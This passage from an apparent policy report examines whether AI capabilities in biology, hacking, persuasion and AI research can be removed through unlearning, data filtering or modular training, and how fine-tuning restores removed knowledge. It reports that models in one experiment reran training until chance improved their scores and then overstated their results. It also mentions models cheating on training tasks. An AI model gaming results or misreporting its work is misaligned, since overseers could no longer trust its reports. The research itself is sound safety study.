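But general models are also starting to do design work. *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes an Anthropic project in which Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. A laboratory tested 211 of them, and 17, or about 8%, attached to their targets as intended. Claude may have used specialised software for part of the work, and a custodian could still restrict that software. But if Claude can do the same work with tools that anyone can download, controlling only the specialised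 models would achieve little.

The cause of recent gains is less clear in biology than in cyber. If Marcus is right that Mythos Preview made no progress in biology, then a large improvement in coding did not carry over to biology, and biological skill needs separate inputs. That would favor a narrow mandate, but his remark is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

### AI research as software and scientific skill

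AI research includes reading earlier work, thinking of a possible improvement, writing the code, training a model with it, looking for errors and deciding what to try next. Epoch AI divided the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

Much of AI research is programming, and the tools that speed up programmers at banks or hospitals also speed up AI researchers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, argued that AI systems already automate a major component of AI research because they can write and test code. According to METR estimates he cited, the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take, rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026.

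METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how a better general model speeds up AI engineering. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, making it about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot study with a single task, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere. Speeding up programs is routine work at any software company, and a developer could hardly remove that skill from a model for AI programs alone.

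Open-ended research is harder for current models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether models could make a discovery on their own. The researchers picked a recent training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. They gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and asked each to invent a technique that beat an existing baseline. Neither model had seen the method, and neither had internet access.

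Neither model came close to the human result. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after a correction for the extra time its technique took. Its small improvement seems to have come from copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote reports that made their results look stronger and more original than they were.

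The researchers also tested newer models whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating that method, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to recreate the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as having them.

Keeping machine learning papers out of a model's training data may not be enough to separate automated AI research from other capabilities. In Epoch AI's experiment, models needed more than knowledge of the method to succeed. They also had to implement it correctly, interpret experiments and recover from failure, and those abilities are useful in every science. A user could also give the model the missing papers.

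*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar view of the current limits, based on two case studies in which agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper. The agents did the engineering but lacked research judgement, and the papers' own authors rejected the results. A developer who trains a model to have better judgement in chemistry or economics will probably improve its judgement in AI research too.

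These failures do not give a custodian a lasting safety margin. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast, with recent models scoring far better than models would have a year earlier. As models gain the skills they still lack, general models will probably become able to automate AI research without anyone training them specifically for it. A custodian may do better to focus on the computing power that the experiments require.

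### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated how far they agreed with a set of political statements, discussed the issue with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers reported the difference, in percentage points, between the participants' final opinions and those of a control group.

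Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.59 points, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.13. Among open models that the researchers had given identical conversational training, the gain was 1.83 points. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, it was 0.32 points and could have been zero.

Post-training often made a bigger difference than scale. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.50 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, although the researchers believe the two were the same size. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to match that gain through scale alone.

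Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, which predicts which reply would most change someone's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model selected one. This raised the persuasiveness of open models by 2.32 points, but of models that companies had already post-trained by only about 0.63. Training a model to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect.

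The scorer raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But the scorer was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, so the small model depended on a frontier model. Without access to such a model, someone would have to train a different scorer, and would also need thousands of recorded conversations with real people.

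Prompting needs no training. When the researchers told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the average persuasive effect was 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when they told the models only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the models personal information about the participants added less than half a point, despite widespread fears about personalised propaganda.

The most persuasive prompts and training methods led models to make more factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying did not seem to cause the increase in persuasion, because telling a model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive. Stopping a model from making false claims might therefore leave most of its persuasive power intact.

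A model that recalls relevant facts quickly and explains them clearly is useful to students, patients and customers. Political persuasion uses the same skill, so a developer cannot easily remove a model's ability to persuade. A developer can decline to train a model for persuasion or refuse requests for propaganda, but other people can use prompts and cheap training to get much of the same effect from a smaller model. Control of all frontier models would be too broad, because it would cover many harmless uses, and it would still not confine the capability to the controlled models.

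How much harm this could do is uncertain. Participants were paid, and many voters may not want to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a machine. But between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later. The study is strong evidence about what makes models more persuasive in conversation, but much weaker evidence about whether they could change an election result.

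### Ranking the four capabilities

None of these studies removed a capability from a model and measured what else the model lost, so any ranking by separability has to be a judgement based on the skills involved and how models acquired them. Cyberattack's place in the ranking is the least certain. It may be as separable as biological design if Millidge is right about the hacking exercises, but it belongs close to AI research if Anthropic is right.

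| Rank, from most to least separable | Capability | Separability | Main reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biological design | Moderate | Knowledge about dangerous pathogens is a fairly narrow target, although laboratory advice is ordinary science | Moderate: a large randomised trial, but with models from mid-2025 |
| 2 | Cyberattack | Low to moderate | Finding flaws is close to ordinary debugging; exploit development may depend partly on targeted practice | Strong on what models can do, weak on what produced the skill |
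| 3 | Persuasion | Low | Models persuade mainly by supplying relevant facts, and users can increase the effect cheaply | Strong on what increases persuasion in conversation, weak on real-world effects |
| 4 | AI research | Very low | The work consists of general programming, experimentation and scientific judgement | Moderate: several small studies point the same way |

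## Filtering hazardous data and unlearning hazardous knowledge

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data, or try to remove it after training by altering the weights, which is called unlearning. Premise 2 of the collapse argument would be false if either method removed the capability thoroughly, withstood tampering and left useful abilities intact. Researchers have tested both methods, mostly on biology, and in October 2026 a Chinese company published a comparison of the two for hacking.

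### How unlearning works

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known unlearning method in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the question set that Ren and colleagues used to compare hazardous knowledge with general capability. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind or leads up to it, to avoid publishing a guide to weapons. Li and colleagues checked these questions against 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to release, and models scored about the same on both sets.

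They called their method CUT, but most researchers now call it representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It works on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the model calculates as it processes text. The aim is to disrupt the activations for hazardous text and preserve them for everything else. The developer takes these steps:

1. Collect a forget set of hazardous text, such as papers on dangerous pathogens, and a retain set of harmless text, for which Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles.
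2. Make two copies of the model and freeze one of them.
3. Run the forget set through the unfrozen copy, and measure the distance between its activations at one layer and a target that lacks the hazardous knowledge.
4. Run the retain set through both copies, and measure the distance between their activations.
5. Adjust the weights of the unfrozen copy to shrink both distances, then repeat with more text.

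The training minimises a quantity called the loss, which has one part for each distance:

loss = ‖A(forget) − target‖² + α · ‖A(retain) − A₀(retain)‖²

A is the unfrozen copy's activations and A₀ is the frozen copy's. The number α sets how strongly the developer protects the retain set. Li and colleagues made the target by shifting the frozen model's activations away from those of an expert and towards those of a novice. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe a later version that uses a random target instead.

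On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, the method cut the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, which is close to the result of random guessing. The model's score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. A larger model, Yi-34B, lost about four points on MMLU.

Losses were larger than the average in subjects close to the target. Zephyr-7B kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers to use as a retain set, but the method worked better with unrelated text, because training on similar material tended to reteach the model what it had just lost. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

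A custodian would have to rely on tests to confirm the removal. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that nobody can tell from the altered weights what RMU has changed.

### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

RMU did well in its first tests. Li and colleagues could not recover the lost knowledge from the model's activations, and an automated search for jailbreaks that quickly succeeded on the original Yi-34B failed on the altered one. Later researchers tried fine-tuning and found that small amounts of it restored much of the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reviewed this work and concluded that several hundred training steps or fewer could consistently undo the existing protections. (In each step, the training algorithm adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of text.)

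The likely explanation is that unlearning mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in the weights. Fine-tuning then only has to reverse a shallow change, which takes far less training than teaching the subject from the beginning.

O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore weaken this protection by accident.

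Researchers have continued to improve unlearning, but mainly by reducing the damage to a model's knowledge of other subjects. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still used WMDP as a test and RMU as a comparison. Its method scored lower than RMU on the hazardous questions and slightly higher on MMLU.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, suggests why the harm spreads. Legitimate and malicious work share technical vocabulary, and a model's early layers process both in much the same way. A model also stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so many concepts share the same weights, and a change aimed at one affects others.

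Ronchetti's remedy is to identify the benign knowledge first. The method runs harmless questions from the same field through the model, such as how to verify a security patch, and finds the main directions in which their activations vary. It then applies a projection P, which deletes any part of an activation that lies in those directions. If h is a harmless activation that lies entirely within them, P · h = 0, so a weight change ΔW has no effect on it:

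ΔW · P · h = 0

Ronchetti tested the method on four models with three to four billion parameters. On Qwen3.5-4B, harmful compliance fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered every matching harmless question correctly. On Gemma-3-4B, harmful compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. A faster variant of the method lowered Gemma's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions only from 41.1% to 39.1%. The method preserved benign scientific knowledge well in these tests, but how much hazardous knowledge it removed depended heavily on the model.

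It also lasted longer than ordinary unlearning, which lost half its effect within 30 steps of fine-tuning. Ronchetti's versions held for all 100 steps of the test, but that test was short. O'Brien and colleagues ran a 10,000-step test on models that had never learned the material.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to the WMDP biology questions, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. To filter the data, a program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary. More than 90% of the documents passed this check, and a small classifier judged the rest. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

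Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the WMDP biology questions. They therefore removed questions that models could answer from the options alone, and created another test in which the model rates each answer separately. Strict filtering lowered the score on this new test from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing. The score on the remaining multiple-choice questions fell from 43.0% to 35.4%, so the model either kept some knowledge or still found some answers by elimination.

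Filtering reduced general knowledge only slightly. The strictly filtered model scored 43.2% on MMLU, compared with 44.9% for the unfiltered one, and a version that used the classifier late in training scored 44.8%. The researchers also checked high-school and college biology separately, but they left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap so much with the hazardous questions. A vaccine developer would be most likely to notice a loss in those two subjects, so the experiment does not show that filtering leaves vaccine research unharmed.

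Filtering withstood fine-tuning for much longer than unlearning did. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. That amount equals only about 0.06% of the text used to train the models, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that it is small. They expect that anyone trying to restore the knowledge would find good training data harder to get than computing power.

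Genome models are a simpler case because they learn from DNA sequences, which biologists already label by species. When the Arc Institute and its partners built Evo 2, an open genome model released in 2025, they left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. As a result, the model performed poorly on those viruses. The developers did not need a classifier to identify dangerous sequences, but they gave up beneficial uses of the model on the same viruses, such as antiviral research. The protection also depends on nobody fine-tuning the open model on the missing genomes, many of which are in public databases.

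### Filtering individual words

A mostly harmless document can contain a few hazardous sentences, and a document filter must either keep or discard all of it. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

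A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training data. In one version of the experiment, the model could read the marked tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced each marked token, so the model never saw it.

The placeholder version worked best. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. If the 1/7,000 ratio held for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the filtered model would know about as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

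The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford found a slight loss in biology and none in more distant subjects. They also tested the worry that a model must understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the model with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and did not refuse ordinary questions noticeably more often.

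Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning text after placeholder filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering. The two teams removed different subjects, used different filters and measured recovery differently, so it is hard to predict how durable document filtering would be in a new case.

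Both teams also worked with models far smaller than those at the frontier. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 1,500 times as many as the largest model in the token experiment. Filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford increased the size of their models, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that a filter misses. Labelling errors already made filtering much less effective in their experiments. Gradient routing, which steers hazardous learning into a removable part of the model, is meant to address this weakness.

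### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skill

In October 2026 Moonshot tried filtering on a model close to the frontier. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company's new open-weight model was getting better at exploiting software flaws during post-training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning stage. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

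Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In each test task, the model received a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to use the flaw to run its own code. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
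| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

A test with a maximum score can make such an effect look smaller than it is, because a model near the top has little room to show improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index allows for this by assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve, on which the gap between a model's capability and the test's difficulty is proportional to ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. The logarithm is −0.69 for K3, 2.25 for the unfiltered K3.1 Pro and 1.45 for the released one. By this measure, the cuts undid 0.80 of a gain of 2.94, or about 27%. The share of tasks failed doubled, from 9.5% for the unfiltered model to 19% for the released one.

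Even so, the released model kept most of the gain, and 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download. The test does not measure how much the cuts would matter against harder targets, where the unfiltered version might have had a larger lead, or how well either version can find a flaw without a hint. It also allowed only three attempts. A patient attacker could make many more, which would raise both versions' success rates and might narrow the gap between them.

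The comparison also bears on the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skill Anthropic attributed to general improvements and Millidge suspected came from targeted exercises. Moonshot came close to running the experiment that would settle this. Its model became very good at writing exploits without the security tasks, which favours Anthropic's explanation. But K3.1 Pro was built from K3, and the cuts did not apply to K3's pretraining. Filtering from the beginning might remove more of the skill.

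There is little sign that the cuts harmed the model's ordinary programming ability. Constantin reported that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Any loss may have been small because Moonshot kept most of what exploit writing requires.

### Facts and skills

The biology and hacking results probably differ because the developers were trying to remove facts in one case and a skill in the other. A fact about a particular virus may appear in only a few thousand documents, and a model that never sees them cannot recall it. A skill such as spotting an unsafe assumption in a program develops from a huge number of examples, most of them harmless, so there is no comparable set of documents for a filter to remove.

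O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge from a small part of the training data, but not against general tendencies, such as using toxic language or going along with harmful requests. Other teams' attempts to make models safer by filtering out toxic text had produced mixed results, which fits this view.

Users can supply a filtered model with the facts it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on summaries of scientific papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well because they could still read and apply a scientific text, even though they lacked the facts themselves. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents.

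This may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues argue, in discussing search tools, that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model. That is convincing when the person is an expert, but a beginner may need help to understand the paper and apply it in a laboratory, and a filtered model can still give that help.

A capable model might also work out a missing fact from general principles that no developer would want to remove. The models in these experiments were too weak to test this. Rathi and Radford see an advantage in making a model reason its way to an answer, because it has to write out more of its thinking. On a hosted service, a monitoring system would then have more text to check.

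Filtering is therefore a better answer to premise 2 for biological design than for hacking, AI research or persuasion, which depend more on general skills than on a narrow set of facts.

### Who would have to filter

One developer's filter does not affect other developers' models. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same hacking tasks, more than the released K3.1 Pro. Someone who wanted an open model's help with hacking could choose DeepSeek's. Constantin reported that Moonshot had the more modest aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do.

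Filtering can protect the public only if every developer capable of building a dangerous model does it, or at least every developer that might publish its weights or have them stolen. Some companies already filter voluntarily. Anthropic has used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering, but none said precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked. A custodian would have to require every such developer to filter, and check that they complied. A national custodian could not impose this rule on foreign companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek without an international agreement.

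The effects of filtering last longer than those of unlearning, but filtering requires earlier intervention. A custodian could test a finished model and order its developer to apply unlearning, but fine-tuning might soon reverse the change. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, when there is no model to test. The custodian would therefore have to set rules for the data in every frontier training run, which is closer to approval than to inspection. Those rules could still be narrow. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed less than a tenth of the documents and left the developer free to train on the rest.

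Some researchers would still need a model with the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. The company could make the complete model by training the filtered one further on the missing material, which would take fairly little compute. A custodian of biological design would then have the well-defined job of holding the complete models while companies sell the filtered ones. But any company that had kept the removed data could also make a complete model, so the custodian would need to keep watching developers after they had trained a compliant one.

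## Modular and specialised models

Data filtering produces one model that lacks the dangerous knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer who wants to offer a fuller version to a vetted laboratory has to pay for more training. Several research teams have tried to avoid this by giving models removable parts, so that most users get a copy without the dangerous knowledge and a few get the complete model. An older idea is to build many specialised systems instead of one general model. In either case, a custodian might need to control only the dangerous part or system.

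### Steering knowledge into a removable part

After each batch of text, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which shows how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. Normally all the weights learn from all the text, so knowledge of viruses is mixed with everything else. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes blocking the gradient in parts of the model, depending on the text. The whole model still makes the prediction, but only a chosen region learns from dangerous material, and the developer can delete that region after training.

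The method also captures related material that nobody labelled. When Cloud and colleagues steered just the word "California" into one small part of a model, words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" ended up there too, an effect they call absorption. Once a region has learned something useful about a subject, it helps to predict other text on that subject, which leaves less for the rest of the model to learn.

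This early version was crude. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers steered 20 words and word fragments related to virology. Deleting the region damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text about as much as its predictions of virology text. A little retraining repaired most of the damage to predictions of ordinary text, but less of the damage to predictions of virology text.

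Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a less damaging version called Selective Gradient Masking. They reserve a small share of the weights for the target subject and sort the training text into three groups:

- On text about the target subject, the whole model makes predictions but only the reserved weights learn.
- On text that is clearly about something else, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
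- On text with no confident label, the whole model makes predictions and learns as usual.

To test how well this handles labelling errors, the researchers trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the remaining weights. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

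Shilov and colleagues then used Selective Gradient Masking to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 after RMU, the standard unlearning method. It also took 350 steps after strict filtering, which discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well as biology, but Selective Gradient Masking kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. It slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5% to 6%, which would be expensive in a frontier training run.

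### How gradient-routed auxiliary modules work

In July 2026 Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They call their design gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a block of neurons that transforms the numbers passing through it. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a small module beside it for each dangerous subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

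h_out = Σ m_i E_i(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E_i is the core or one of the modules, and m_i is a switch set to 1 or 0. The core's switch is always 1. If only the virology module is on, the output is E_core(h_in) + E_virology(h_in). Setting a module's switch to 0 removes its contribution, and a developer who plans to publish the weights can delete the module.

The subject of each batch of training text determines which parts of the model learn from it. The percentages here are from the researchers' main experiment on dangerous subjects:

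| Training text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, plus one random module 20% of the time | All the parts that made the prediction |
| On a dangerous subject | The core and that subject's module | The module always, the core 50% of the time |

Occasionally turning on a random module during training on general text teaches the model to perform well whether or not its modules are on. In this experiment, the general weights were frozen only about half the time when the model learned from dangerous text, so some of the dangerous knowledge could still reach them. Anthropic's summary of the work, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes them as frozen every time.

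### Measuring removal with the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a subject by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token more accurately. Equal differences in loss can represent very different amounts of training, so they convert loss into a compute ratio:

compute ratio = baseline training steps needed to reach the model's loss ÷ baseline training steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss

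The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data. The researchers fit a curve to its loss during training, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of steps and A, s₀ and α are constants. They use this curve to calculate how many steps the baseline needs to reach a given loss.

For example, suppose A = 8, s₀ = 0 and α = 0.1, and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss on virology text is 8 × 10,000^(−0.1), or about 3.18. A second model, with its virology module off, has a loss of 3.41. The baseline reached that loss after (8 ÷ 3.41)^10 steps, or about 5,000, so the second model's compute ratio is 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5. In this example, a loss only 7% higher corresponds to half as much training.

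A ratio of 0.5 does not mean that the model is half as dangerous, because much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is knowing English and how scientists write, and the model keeps that knowledge. The ratio is more useful for comparing methods than for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### What the GRAM experiments found

The researchers first trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million children's stories. They gave four of the 48 story topics their own modules and compared the result with five models trained on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and four with just one of them each. The average compute ratio was 0.95 on topics whose modules were on, compared with 0.96 for filtering, and 0.77 on removed topics, compared with 0.78. With its aliens module off, the model continued a story about a strange whirring sound by introducing tiny robots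 in the fields instead of a spaceship.

Keeping the subjects apart makes removal cleaner, but the developer gives up some general performance. In another test on the stories, the researchers varied how often the core learned from the four topics. When it never did, the ratio was 0.69 on removed topics and 0.90 on general text. When it always did, the ratios rose to 0.89 and 0.97.

The next experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects. Each subject had its own module. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Switching a module off removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering the training data did, and general performance stayed close to the baseline.

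The removal also held up about as well as filtering when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the missing subject, whereas knowledge suppressed by an unlearning method mostly came back. But this attack was mild, using only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with the roughly 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models.

Four modules that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 versions of one model. Producing all 16 by filtering would take 16 training runs, while GRAM needs one, which uses as much compute as the baseline. Roland and colleagues measured only some of these combinations. Virology performance did not drop when all four modules were on, even though the model had never trained that way. The main rival design, which adds small sets of weights called adapters to a filtered model, performed worse when several adapters were on together.

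GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When the researchers hid half of the labels from a 400-million-parameter model, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. This may be the design's most useful advantage, because real training data is never fully labelled.

Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM gave results close to filtering's at every size, and larger models fell further behind their baselines on virology when the virology module was off, though the two largest sizes had only one run each. They caution that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than smaller ones. A custodian needs to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and a model far behind its baseline could still be able to.

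The researchers have not tested GRAM at frontier scale, and their largest model had less than a five-hundredth of the parameters of Kimi K3. They measured how well the models predicted text, which they acknowledge may not reflect performance on real tasks. They also don't know how post-training would affect the separation, and some dangerous capabilities may overlap too much with useful ones for any method to separate them. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

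### Adding removable parts to an existing model

GRAM has to be in place from the start of pretraining, but in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced REX, a method that moves knowledge within a finished model. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. It copies the experts the router uses most for hazardous text, trains the copies on that text, and trains the original experts to work without the copies. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to remove any hazardous knowledge that remains.

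In a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, deleting the added experts lowered the score on the WMDP biology questions by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary data, the biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best rival method, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

This is much larger than any model in the GRAM experiments, but the fine-tuning test favours REX. The test restores the removable experts before fine-tuning, so that they can absorb hazardous knowledge, and deletes them afterwards. An outsider who downloads the public version would fine-tune it without those experts. The result is good evidence that a developer can keep improving a model without undoing the removal, but weaker evidence that the removal would withstand a determined attacker.

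As with filtering, a custodian of biological design could hold the complete model while companies sell the public version. But with removable modules, the complete model would exist at the company throughout training, where an employee could misuse it or a thief could copy it. A filtered model avoids this risk because it never contains the dangerous knowledge. The custodian would need to inspect how each frontier developer labelled its data, trained the modules and guarded the complete weights. It would also need the power to require removable modules, unless it could rely on companies to adopt them voluntarily.

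### Hacking and AI research are harder to put in a module

GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on academic papers about security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. Deleting it made the model worse at predicting such papers, but nobody tested whether it made the model worse at breaking into computers. That effect might be small, since Kimi K3.1 Pro could still exploit most of the flaws in its test after Moonshot removed security material from the model's later training.

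A developer who wanted a module for hacking skill would have to decide which examples belong in it. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks based on known vulnerabilities, covers analysing a flaw, demonstrating it and writing an exploit. Maintainers and attackers can use the same words to request a demonstration of a flaw. Putting all three kinds of task in the module would make the public model worse at fixing software. Including only exploit writing would leave the public model with most of what an attacker needs. The custodian could give the module to vetted maintainers, but far more people need to find bugs than need to study dangerous biological viruses.

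There is some evidence that a model's skill at writing exploits can lag behind its general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 was far behind American models at exploiting flaws, and connected this with US allegations that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of an Anthropic model. A model trained on another model's ordinary answers may not learn skills that those answers rarely show. But the weakness did not last, since Kimi K3.1 Pro scored much higher on Moonshot's own test.

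Developers could also apply routing to reinforcement learning, where models may acquire some of their hacking skill. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, did this to stop models from learning to cheat on their training tasks. When a monitor caught a model cheating, training on that attempt updated only a removable set of neurons. A similar design could confine what a model learns from hacking exercises, but it couldn't remove what the model learns from ordinary coding.

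AI research is an even worse fit for a module. A module could hold particular facts, such as a company's training methods, but the work depends mostly on programming, running experiments and judging results. Even facts can be hard to remove if a model can work them out. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) gave each of about six million Wikipedia articles its own combination of removable neurons. Switching off an article's neurons removed most of the facts found only there, but the model could still infer some of them from what it had learned elsewhere, as could a model that had never read the article.

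More capable models will probably be able to infer more of the removed knowledge. In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, one participant replied that a model would still have to read a lot of virology before it could help, which takes computing power. That is a reasonable defence for virology but a weak one for AI research, where the dangerous skills are the general ones that remain in the core.

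### Specialised systems instead of one general model

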